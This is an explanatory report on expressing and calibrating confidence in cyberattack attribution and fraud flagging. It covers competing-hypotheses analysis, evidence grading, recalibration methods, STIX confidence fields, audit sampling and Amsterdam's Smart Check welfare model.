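A likelihood ratio is only useful if the analyst compares the accusation with the right alternatives. The best-known method for listing alternatives is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps and calls the method "surprisingly effective". In outline, analysts:

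1. list every plausible explanation and all the relevant evidence
2. mark whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation
3. set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well
4. favour the explanation with the fewest conflicts
5. check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and note what future evidence would change it.

If an analyst investigating an attack lists only rival threat actors as explanations, they can only choose whom to accuse. The list should always include innocent shared infrastructure, meaning that the attackers use, mention or share a server with an ordinary service whose owner has nothing to do with them. For example, an analyst might find a weather website's domain in a malicious program.

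| Evidence | The owner runs the attack | Attackers have hijacked the site | Innocent shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain appears in the program's code | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The site has had ordinary users for eight years | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| The program checks that the site is online, but sends it no data | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

The evidence in the first row fits every explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Koi's correction mentions no other kind of evidence against MeetingTV's domain.

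Experiments have not shown that the method improves analysts' judgement. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use the method or to work without it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each.

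| What analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts think more about which clues were useful, but most of them ignored the base rates, which the method leaves out. The method also counts conflicts without using the strength of supporting evidence. The experiment had so few analysts that it might not have detected a modest difference in accuracy.

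Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence graded for reliability and credibility, with grades similar to those security vendors use. The method didn't make people's probabilities more consistent with each other. Six experiments, including these two, show little or no overall benefit and some risk of harm. But these two gave participants the possible explanations, so they couldn't test whether the method helps an analyst think of an innocent one.

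Results with language models are mixed. In *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models proposed explanations for incomplete evidence in fields such as accident investigation, and could choose from 12 structured techniques, including this one. The techniques raised one model's score by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a rating scale where the models differed by over 360 points. The models sometimes narrowed their list of explanations too much, which in an attack investigation could mean dropping the innocent explanation.

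The table is still worth making because it records whether anybody considered innocence and which evidence ruled it out. But the confidence figure should come from the starting odds and likelihood ratios, because a count of conflicts isn't a probability.

### One vendor's grades and provisional names

Security vendors rarely publish likelihood ratios. According to Hilt, Trend Micro instead grades evidence with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. A1 is the best grade, and common kinds of evidence have default grades.

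| Evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single IP address | D4 | Unrelated people share, rent and reuse addresses |
| A custom-built program for loading malware | A2 | It takes effort to build, and groups often reuse it |
| The same username on several forums | B2 | Somebody may have bought or imitated it |
| Repeated attacks on one industry | B2 | Other groups may have the same target |

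Analysts can't change these grades during an investigation. Confidence rises only when evidence accumulates across four areas (the attackers, their tools, their infrastructure and their victims) and analysts have ruled out the best rival explanation.

Fixed grades stop an analyst from overrating a favourite clue, but they can't reflect the details of a case. Unit 42 allows adjustments, such as raising an IP address's grade if the address is written into the malware and there is live traffic between the attackers' server and infected computers. Requiring live traffic as well is a good safeguard against the kind of error Koi made.

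In Trend Micro's scheme, the best credibility grade means "confirmed by other sources", while Unit 42 specifies that the sources must be independent. If they don't have to be independent, a copied report can raise the grade of the report it copied. Neither company's description includes a record of how often its attributions proved right, so a reader can't convert a grade into a probability.

Both companies also give unproven clusters provisional names. Trend Micro might call one SHADOW-EARTH-007, where "Earth" stands for espionage and the number is sequential. Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors* (2025) describes a cluster that Unit 42 tracked as CL-STA-0043 in 2022 and 2023, treated as a temporary group, TGR-STA-0043, in 2024, and named Phantom Taurus in September 2025.

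Giving a cluster a provisional name protects known groups from premature blame, but firewalls will still block an innocent business's domain if it is on the cluster's indicator list.

### Correcting a model's confidence

With enough past results, a developer can recalibrate a model's stated confidence. The model in the earlier calibration example was right 60 times out of 100 at 90% confidence and 50 times out of 100 at 60%, so its 90% would be adjusted to 60% and its 60% to 50%.

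Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to such results:

1. For each past answer, record the model's confidence p and whether the answer was right.
2. Convert p to log odds: s = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Find the values of a and b for which the formula q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)) best predicts the recorded results.
4. Put each new confidence through the formula and use q instead.

In this example, a is about 0.23 and b is about −0.09. The formula lowers 90% confidence to 60%, 60% to 50%, and a new answer's 80% to about 56%.

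Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence should never mean a lower chance of being right:

1. Sort past answers by confidence and work out the share that were right at each level.
2. Wherever that share falls as confidence rises, merge the neighbouring levels and use their average.
3. Repeat until the share never falls.

For instance, equal numbers of answers at 60, 70, 80 and 90% confidence might have been right 40, 55, 45 and 70% of the time. Merging the middle two gives 40, 50, 50 and 70%. This method can follow any rising pattern, but it needs more data than Platt scaling because it can mistake chance variation for a pattern.

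Neither method helps a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, applied Platt scaling to Kitsune, a system that detects attacks in network traffic. Kitsune's calibration error fell to 0.037, but the system was still little better than chance at ranking attacks above harmless traffic.

A correction can also stop working when conditions change. In Santillana's tests, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method when the models were tested on later traffic that included a new type of attack. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a similar problem when a correction was moved from one set of trivia questions to another.

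Both methods need verified past answers, and attribution has few. Confessions and convictions are rare, and American prosecutors took more than two years to charge anyone over Olympic Destroyer. Other vendors' attributions are a poor substitute for the same reason that they are a poor standard for scoring benchmarks.

Testing whether a vendor's stated confidence is accurate takes many checked attributions. If a vendor made 50 attributions with 80% confidence and 40 were right, its true success rate at that level could still plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Narrower claims, such as whether a domain received stolen data, are easier to check and therefore easier to calibrate.

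### Naming nobody

When the evidence is weak, a model or analyst should be able to abstain. Santillana tested this by leaving one type of attack out of the training data and then showing it to the model, so any attack type the model named was wrong. These were types of network attack, not threat actors, but the problem resembles meeting an unknown group. On one dataset, a model that needed 50% confidence to answer abstained on 37.5% of cases and named a wrong attack type in 55%. When it needed 99% confidence, it abstained on 97.3% and named a wrong type in 0.66%.

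On another dataset, the 99% threshold made the model abstain on only 17.8% of cases, because it classified most of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic with very high confidence. A threshold that works in one setting can therefore fail in another.

Telling a language model to answer only when it is sure isn't enough either. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a rule that required 75% confidence to answer. Adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Larger models have responded more to such rules in other tests, but they may still use their own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o became more likely to answer than abstain at about 77% confidence.

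It is safer to have separate software compare the recalibrated confidence with a threshold. Santillana gives the standard rule for choosing the threshold. If abstaining does λ times as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − λ. For example, if leaving an attack unattributed does a tenth of the harm of blaming the wrong group, the threshold is 90%.

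### A higher bar for more harmful actions

The same evidence can justify one action and not another. The threshold formula for fraud scores, F / (F + M), can also set the confidence needed for each action. Here F is the harm from acting against an innocent party, and M is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. The values below are invented, with M fixed at 10.

| Action | F | Required probability |
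|---|---|---|
| Watch the traffic more closely | 1 | 9% |
| Block the domain | 15 | 60% |
| Name the culprit in public | 90 | 90% |
| Give police the name of a suspect | 190 | 95% |

By these thresholds, the group in the first example warrants watching at 47%. Counting the hosting company twice raises the figure to 64%, which would wrongly justify blocking the group.

An analyst needs to know that visiting a domain is dangerous before blocking it, but needs to know that the owner took part in the attack before accusing them. If attackers have hijacked a bakery's website, the probability that the site is dangerous may be 95%, while the probability that the bakery took part is close to zero. A single confidence figure for the whole report can't represent both probabilities.

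The consequences of a mistake also vary between cases. Blocking an address that thousands of people share should require more confidence than blocking one domain. Publishing a name often adds little protection, because customers can block a dangerous domain without knowing who runs it. That lowers M and raises the required confidence further. But requiring this much confidence also lets some state-backed attackers avoid public blame, and a government that wants to impose sanctions may reasonably value naming them more.

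Police can get evidence that a company can't, which is an argument for passing on weaker suspicions. That argument holds only if police investigate before making an arrest, and in Angela Lipps's case they didn't check whether she had been in North Dakota. A company can still report a crime without naming a suspect, however unsure it is who committed it.

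## How should that confidence be put into words and passed on?

Suppose an analyst concludes that a group is 70% likely to be behind an attack. That figure may rest on six months of server logs or on a single forum post, and a reader who sees only "70%" can't tell which. A good report therefore gives the likelihood (how probable the claim is) separately from the confidence (how good the evidence is).

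### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires American intelligence analysts to keep likelihood and confidence separate. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies. Analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms.

| Chance | Usual term | Alternative term |
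|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and the analysts' understanding of the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that Y is likely responsible" breaks this rule because a reader may think "high" strengthens "likely".

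A separate confidence level indicates how easily an estimate could change. Someone who must act immediately doesn't need it, because weak evidence should already have pulled the estimate towards the base rate. But if a 70% estimate rests on one forum post, a phone call to the accused company might cut it to 10%, so the analyst should call before publishing.

A confidence level also needs an explanation. According to the US National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required intelligence agencies to evaluate how well their analysts express uncertainty.

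For individual pieces of evidence, many analysts use the Admiralty code, the source of Trend Micro's letters and numbers.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
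| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades can differ widely. A respected firm may pass on a doubtful rumour (A4), and an unknown forum user may post a file fingerprint that several laboratories then confirm (F1). F and 6 mean the analyst has no basis for a grade, so they aren't the worst grades.

### How people read the words

People disagree about what "likely" means, as shown by earlier experiments collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). In a 1967 study, people put "likely" at 72% on average. In a 1982 study, the middle half of answers ran from 55% to 85%, so about a quarter of people put it at 85% or more, above ODNI's range.

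*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, so "Domain X is possibly linked to group Y" gives a reader very little information. The paper also cites research in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. A reader who thinks Chinese hackers are behind most attacks may therefore read "possibly Chinese" as a higher probability than the analyst meant.

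Putting the percentage range next to a probability term helps readers interpret it as intended. In 2019 Wintle and colleagues tested ODNI's scale on 924 people online. When the range appeared in brackets after each term, people's interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they saw no percentages. Giving the scale in a separate window or a pop-up note didn't help much, so a security vendor that defines its terms only on a separate web page probably does little to prevent misreadings.

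"High confidence" is harder to test because it has no agreed percentage to compare people's answers with. ODNI doesn't assign one because confidence describes the evidence, not the chance that the claim is true. Readers may still treat the phrase as a probability.

### How language models use the words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the percentages that 19 language models gave for 11 expressions of probability with the combined results of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched their percentages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher percentages than people did. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. A model that summarises a cautious report may therefore overstate a suspicion that the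 analyst called "possible".

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano was off by 26.8 and Llama 3 8B by 27.7, both worse than the 25-point error from always answering 50. A firm that uses a small, cheap model to process thousands of reports should pass on the original number, because the model may not recover it from the words.

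A model's prior beliefs can also distort how it reads words like "possibly." Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models read the same word as a higher probability when it is attached to a statement they already believe, and that this effect was much larger in models than in people. A model that has read many reports blaming Lazarus for bank thefts may read "possibly Lazarus" in a new report as a higher probability than the writer meant.

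Models can also drop a caveat when they write reports. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that turns social media posts into threat reports, and its developers checked 1,000 of the reports by hand. Twenty were false positives. In 12 of those, the system had listed the address of a security vendor, news site or reference site as an indicator because the post mentioned it. In four others, it had turned discussion of a software flaw into a claim, without enough evidence, that attackers were using it. Another 15 reports had major quality problems, and in nine of those the system had overstated the severity of a threat that had only one source. These errors were rare, but most made the threat look more certain or serious than it was.

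### When a report becomes data

STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat data, has a confidence field. OASIS Open (2025), which maintains STIX, defines it as a whole number from 0 to 100 that gives the creator's confidence that the data is correct. A sender therefore has one number for both the likelihood of the claim and the quality of the evidence.

OASIS Open also specifies how software must convert the number to and from several verbal scales. The conversions can change the sender's meaning.

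| What the sender chooses | Number stored | What another product may show |
|---|---|---|
| "High", on a low-to-high scale | 85 | "Confirmed by other sources", on the Admiralty scale |
| "Doubtful", on the Admiralty scale | 30 | "Medium", on a low-to-high scale |
| "Likely", on ODNI's scale | 70 | "High", on a low-to-high scale |

STIX's version of ODNI's scale also has different boundaries, so a claim that an analyst puts at 92% is "very likely" under ODNI's rules but "almost certain" in a product that follows STIX.

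The designers of STIX discussed this problem before they adopted the confidence field. One of them described a "high" rating that another tool would display as confirmed, and asked, "But was it actually confirmed by other sources?" (OASIS, 2016). Another, Dave Cridland, objected that the Admiralty code can't map to a single confidence score (quoted in Keirstead, 2016).

OASIS Open's conversion table covers only the credibility number, so the letter for source reliability is easily lost. dogesec, a small vendor, shows that the threat intelligence platform OpenCTI stores the letter in a custom field, which other products may not recognise. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* shows an example of an imported indicator with its source reliability blank.

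#### Why the number may be missing or ignored

A 2017 proposal in the OASIS archives made the STIX confidence field optional, and senders can still leave it empty. Estimating confidence honestly takes effort, and the sender gains little if recipients don't use the number. Software that receives STIX data only has to read the required fields, so a firewall can ignore the number and still meet the standard.

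Recipients also have little reason to trust a number if they don't know how the sender chose it. For *The "Big Beast to Tackle"*, Geras and Schreck (2024) interviewed 25 experts about the quality of threat intelligence. They write that many organisations recognise the need for good intelligence but may struggle to assess it systematically.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to fill this gap in its free service for sharing indicators. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) sets out a procedure that CISA's software used to grade what participants sent in. Senders could use the same procedure to fill in the confidence field. For an indicator that the sender considers malicious, it works as follows, stopping at the first match:

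1. If the indicator is on a list of known harmless ones, it scores 10 ("improbable").
2. If the organisation has observed it, it scores 90 ("confirmed").
3. If one of the organisation's analysts has verified it, it scores 70 ("probably true").
4. If another source has confirmed it, it scores 50 ("possibly true").
5. Otherwise, it scores 30 ("doubtfully true").

Giving only 50 points for a second source is sensible, because lists often copy each other. The second step is riskier. CISA may have meant observations of attacks, but read literally, the step gives an innocent company's domain 90 points because an employee visited it, unless the domain is on the harmless list. The Vermont utility had seen a listed address this way, when an employee checked Yahoo email. The procedure also ignores the sender's reputation, which the Admiralty code rates with a letter.

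### How a hedge becomes a block

A firewall either lets a connection through or refuses it. If it blocks every domain with a confidence of 60 or more, it treats a domain at 61 the same as one at 99. The person trying to reach the site sees only that it doesn't load.

A product also needs a rule for indicators that have no confidence score. If it blocks every indicator except those with a low score, it will block an unscored one as if the sender were certain. A product that requires a minimum score would ignore the same indicator, even if it came from an excellent source that never assigns scores. Sending unscored indicators to an analyst avoids both errors but takes more work.

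*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a stricter design that allows automatic blocking only when a finding has enough corroboration. Of 489 findings in valid STIX format, 48 (9.8%) qualified. When the system analysed a copy of AgentTesla, a known malicious program, the file's fingerprint qualified after the public malware database MalwareBazaar confirmed it. The addresses the program contacted did not qualify, because no second source had linked them to an attack. Such a rule would have kept MeetingTV's domain off automatic blocklists if its appearance in the code was the only evidence.

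The 9.8% isn't a general estimate. The test files came from MalwareBazaar, so MalwareBazaar was almost guaranteed to confirm their fingerprints, which made up 34 of the 48. The researchers also don't claim that the other 441 findings were false positives. Some were probably real threats that the rule would have been slow to block.

### Sightings and expiry dates

A confidence score can become wrong within months, so recipients need a way to report mistakes and senders need a way to limit how long an entry lasts. MISP, a free platform that many organisations use to share threat data, has a feature called sightings that lets recipients report that they have seen an indicator, that it was a false positive, or that it has expired.

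By default, MISP shows a sighting only to the organisation that reported it and the one that created the entry. If a hospital reports that a listed address belongs to its payroll provider, a bank that is about to load the same list won't see the report unless the administrator has changed this setting. But sharing sightings more widely can reveal that an organisation was under attack.

MISP can also lower an indicator's score as it ages, using this formula:

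score = base score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the indicator's lifetime, and δ sets how fast the score falls. With a base score of 80, a lifetime of 30 days and δ = 1, the score is 40 after 15 days. If the organisation blocks only indicators with a score of at least 30, the block ends on the 19th day.

An ordinary sighting resets t to zero, which makes sense for an attacker's server that is still active. But if an organisation's software records every visit to a listed address as a sighting, the listing for an innocent business with daily visitors will never expire. The formula has no term for false-positive reports, so somebody has to act on those separately.

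STIX has a simpler system, in which the sender can give an indicator an end date. An indicator without one has no time limit. If Koi's indicators had carried a 30-day limit and vendors had followed it, blocks based on them would have ended on 29 January, two weeks before Koi corrected the report. An expiry date doesn't help a business during those 30 days, and an attacker can wait for it to pass. The right limit depends on the kind of indicator. An IP address may have a new user within days, while a file fingerprint will always identify the same file.

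### One accusation, rewritten

Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "Domain X belongs to group Y". A calibrated version might read:

> Between 2 and 9 March we collected three copies of a program that steals passwords. In our tests, each copy downloaded a settings file from domain X. We saw no stolen data go there. Group Y likely controls X (about 60%). Our confidence is low because this judgement rests mainly on Y's past use of the program, which at least one other group has also used. Another attacker may control X (about 15%), or X may be an ordinary file-sharing service whose owner has nothing to do with the attack (about 25%). We have written to the owner and are waiting for a reply. Evidence that X has ordinary customers would lower our estimate for Y. Proof that the same person pays for X and for a server that Y controls would raise it. We will review this entry by 8 April.

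The first paragraph gives only what the analysts observed, so another firm can repeat the test without accepting their conclusion. The other paragraphs give a 75% probability that an attacker controls X, but the case against Y is weaker. Under the invented thresholds in the previous section, this would justify blocking X but not naming Y in public. Blocking only the address of the settings file would be better still, because it would spare any ordinary customers of X.

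The rewritten version is much longer, and short claims are easier to read and share. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can make restraint harder for intelligence analysts. A vendor could shorten the statement to "X is possibly linked to Y", but nobody could check that claim later. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. "About 60%" is a judgement the vendor can test by checking how often its 60% claims prove correct.

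STIX can preserve much of this, because the indicator and its link to a group are separate objects, each with its own confidence field. The vendor can give the indicator a confidence of 75 and the link to Y a confidence of 60, and set 8 April as the end date. The alternatives can go only into a free-text description, which a firewall won't use. The vendor can also leave the link to Y out of the feed, because firewalls don't need it.

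## How can accusations be audited and undone?

A vendor that sets a date for reviewing an accusation, as in the rewritten report on domain X, still needs a way to check whether the accusation was right. Its own case files are a poor guide because they cover only cases that somebody flagged and investigated. They also include investigators' mistakes, counting an accusation as a success if an investigator wrongly found an innocent person guilty and as a false alarm if the investigator cleared a guilty one.

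### Checking cases nobody flagged

Outcomes are missing for cases that nobody investigated, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The usual remedy is random sampling. In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims and flags 200. Investigators find fraud in 120 of these and clear the other 80. The records therefore show a precision of 60% and no missed fraud, because nobody investigated the 9,800 unflagged claims. An auditor then draws random samples from each group, shuffles them together, and gives them to reviewers who see the claimants' documents but not the flag, the score or the first verdict.

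| Group | Claims | Fraud in the records | Audit sample | Fraud in the sample | Estimated fraud in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, found guilty | 120 | 120 | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| Flagged, cleared | 80 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Never flagged | 9,800 | 0 | 490 | 5 | 100 |

Precision is therefore about 50%, and the system catches only half of the fraud. The agency has wrongly punished about 30 people. Shuffling the cases matters because reviewers who received only confirmed frauds would expect to find guilt. Even with shuffling, reviewers can repeat an error in the documents, such as a wrong travel record.

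The auditor checked one in two flagged claims but only one in 20 of the others, so each flagged claim in the sample has to count as two and each unflagged claim as 20. Without these weights, the estimated fraud rate would be 9% (55 of 590 claims), when the real rate is 2%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if audits concentrate on high scores, a plain average of the audited cases can stay wrong no matter how many there are.

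The reviewers found only five frauds in the sample of 490, so the true count of missed frauds could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230. A larger sample would narrow this range. Precision depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers check, so an agency with a million claims would not need many more reviews than this one to estimate the rate equally well.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random, as well as those it finds suspicious. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 of the random audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They estimate that the IRS, which doesn't record race, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The random audits let them simulate other selection rules, which they could not have done with files on suspicious returns alone. Among people claiming a tax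 credit for low earners, a rule that looked for the most unpaid tax would have audited Black claimants less often than others. Much of the gap came from the decision to look for overclaimed credits instead.

High precision can also hide many missed cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines labels that an AI model gave to job postings. About 95% of the positive labels were correct, but an estimate based on them was still nearly 40% too low because the model had missed other postings. An audit concerned with false accusations should focus mainly on flagged cases, because that is where the harm occurs. But it also needs some unflagged cases to estimate the base rate and to see whether the system checks one group more than that group's conduct warrants.

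### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias before relying on it, and then abandoned it. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by three news organisations. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so even an investigation that clears someone can be distressing.

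Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to stop people from receiving money they would later have to repay.

Smart Check showed how much each input added to an application's score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender and nationality, and removed age after its Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The council still wanted the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate.

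The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that audited the model, more than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The label was also open to interpretation, and any prejudice among past investigators could have passed into the model.

#### Four ways to measure bias

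The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The experts may have expected to find something wrong because they checked only flagged applications. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
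| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. No adjustment can equalise all four if the groups differ in the share of people who deserve investigation. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved it, but that difference may partly reflect how officials had judged the applicants.

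The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality who had deserved investigation and to people without one who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This nearly removed the gap between nationalities but widened a gap the city had not examined, between parents and other applicants.

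#### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot led to more investigations, not fewer, and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. More than half the cases in the model's training data were suspicious, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it could have corrected the number of flags, but not necessarily the bias.

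The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the aggregate data, so its account of performance is easier to check. But the city has a point that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants, half of whom were women. A 22% gap would then mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five.

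Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

Supporters thought the city ended the pilot too early. Its manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had called for an end to the project and considered it "fundamentally a bad idea" to judge people by data on others' past behaviour. A council member objected to the cost and asked whether the money could have paid for staff to talk to residents.

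Certainty is too strict a condition, since no test can provide it for software or caseworkers. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. That is a good argument for small pilots that can be stopped, and Amsterdam's worked in that sense. The pilot's weaker results were still reason enough to stop, because a model that leads to more people being investigated without more errors being found has no benefit to weigh against its risks.

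### What an audit needs

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving outsiders the applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Security vendors could let outsiders test confidential evidence the same way. This requires trust in whoever runs the tests, and it works only if the institution has kept its records. Amsterdam could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some figures differed from those in its earlier bias report.

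An AI-assisted attribution needs the following records.

| What to keep | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The inputs, the model's version and its full output | Whether the model invented a link or misread real evidence |
| The source of each link, and who first observed it | Whether two reports rest on one observation |
| Who approved the claim, and what they checked | Whether a person examined the evidence or only the output |
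| Wrong flags by group, such as nationality or size of business | Who bears the errors |
| Appeals, reversals and the time each took | How long innocent parties wait |

The model's original output should be saved, because rerunning the model later may produce a different answer and the vendor may have retired that version. MeetingTV would need the first three records from Koi to learn how its domain entered the report. The number of reversals should appear next to the total number of accusations, because many people never appeal.

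The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once its delayed rules for those systems apply. That minimum is short, given that one of the Michigan claimants says she learned of the fraud findings against her only years later.

In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority set five conditions for software that selects people for checks. Agencies must test the software for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterward. A person must meaningfully review the case before any legal consequence, the selection must have no other significant effect, and people must be able to learn about the selection if a decision follows. In June 2026, the interior ministry reported in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* that bias testing was not yet routine and that agencies' decisions didn't mention the selection.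 A national standard for bias testing is still in development.

Dutch agencies also told researchers that they don't keep or share the software's selections. This protects people from a lasting mark of suspicion, but it means auditors can't tell whom the software picked. A log that only auditors can open, deleted after the last possible appeal, would protect people and still allow audits.

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission on discrimination, goes further in *Principes voor profilering* (2026). It urges the government to stop data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone instead, arguing that evidence for the benefits of profiling is often missing. Random checks spread the burden evenly, but in the example of 10,000 claims, 200 random checks would find about four frauds and trouble 196 innocent people, while the detector's 200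 flags include 100 frauds. A small random sample alongside the detector gives most of the evidence while troubling far fewer innocent people, especially if reviewers begin with documents the agency already holds.

The number of decisions an institution must check depends on the purpose of the audit. Estimating the AI's error rate takes only a few hundred checks, which a large bank or vendor can easily do. Keeping uncorrected errors below a chosen limit can take many more. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random checking as a baseline for this second purpose. To guarantee a limit of 5% without knowing how good the AI is, an institution would have to check 95% of decisions, because every unchecked decision might be wrong. Choosing cases by the AI's confidence can reduce the number of checks.

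### Undoing a wrong accusation

An accusation is easiest to correct before publication. A researcher can ask a company a narrow question, such as whether its server receives data from a particular extension. This may tip off an attacker, but only days earlier than publication would, and the researcher can save copies of the evidence first. If the owner is a serious suspect, or a police operation is under way, the researcher can ask the hosting provider or the police instead. In the meantime, a dangerous domain can go on a blocklist without a public claim about its owner.

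After an accusation is published, the accused party needs a named contact and a deadline. Published removal policies differ in who can request removal and how long it takes.

| List | Who can ask for removal | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | The site's owner, after proving control of it | About a day for phishing, a few days for malware; free |
| Spamhaus Block List | The network provider, not its customer | No fixed time; free |
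| UCEPROTECT Level 1, an email blocklist | Nobody needs to ask | Seven days after the last spam, or sooner for a fee |

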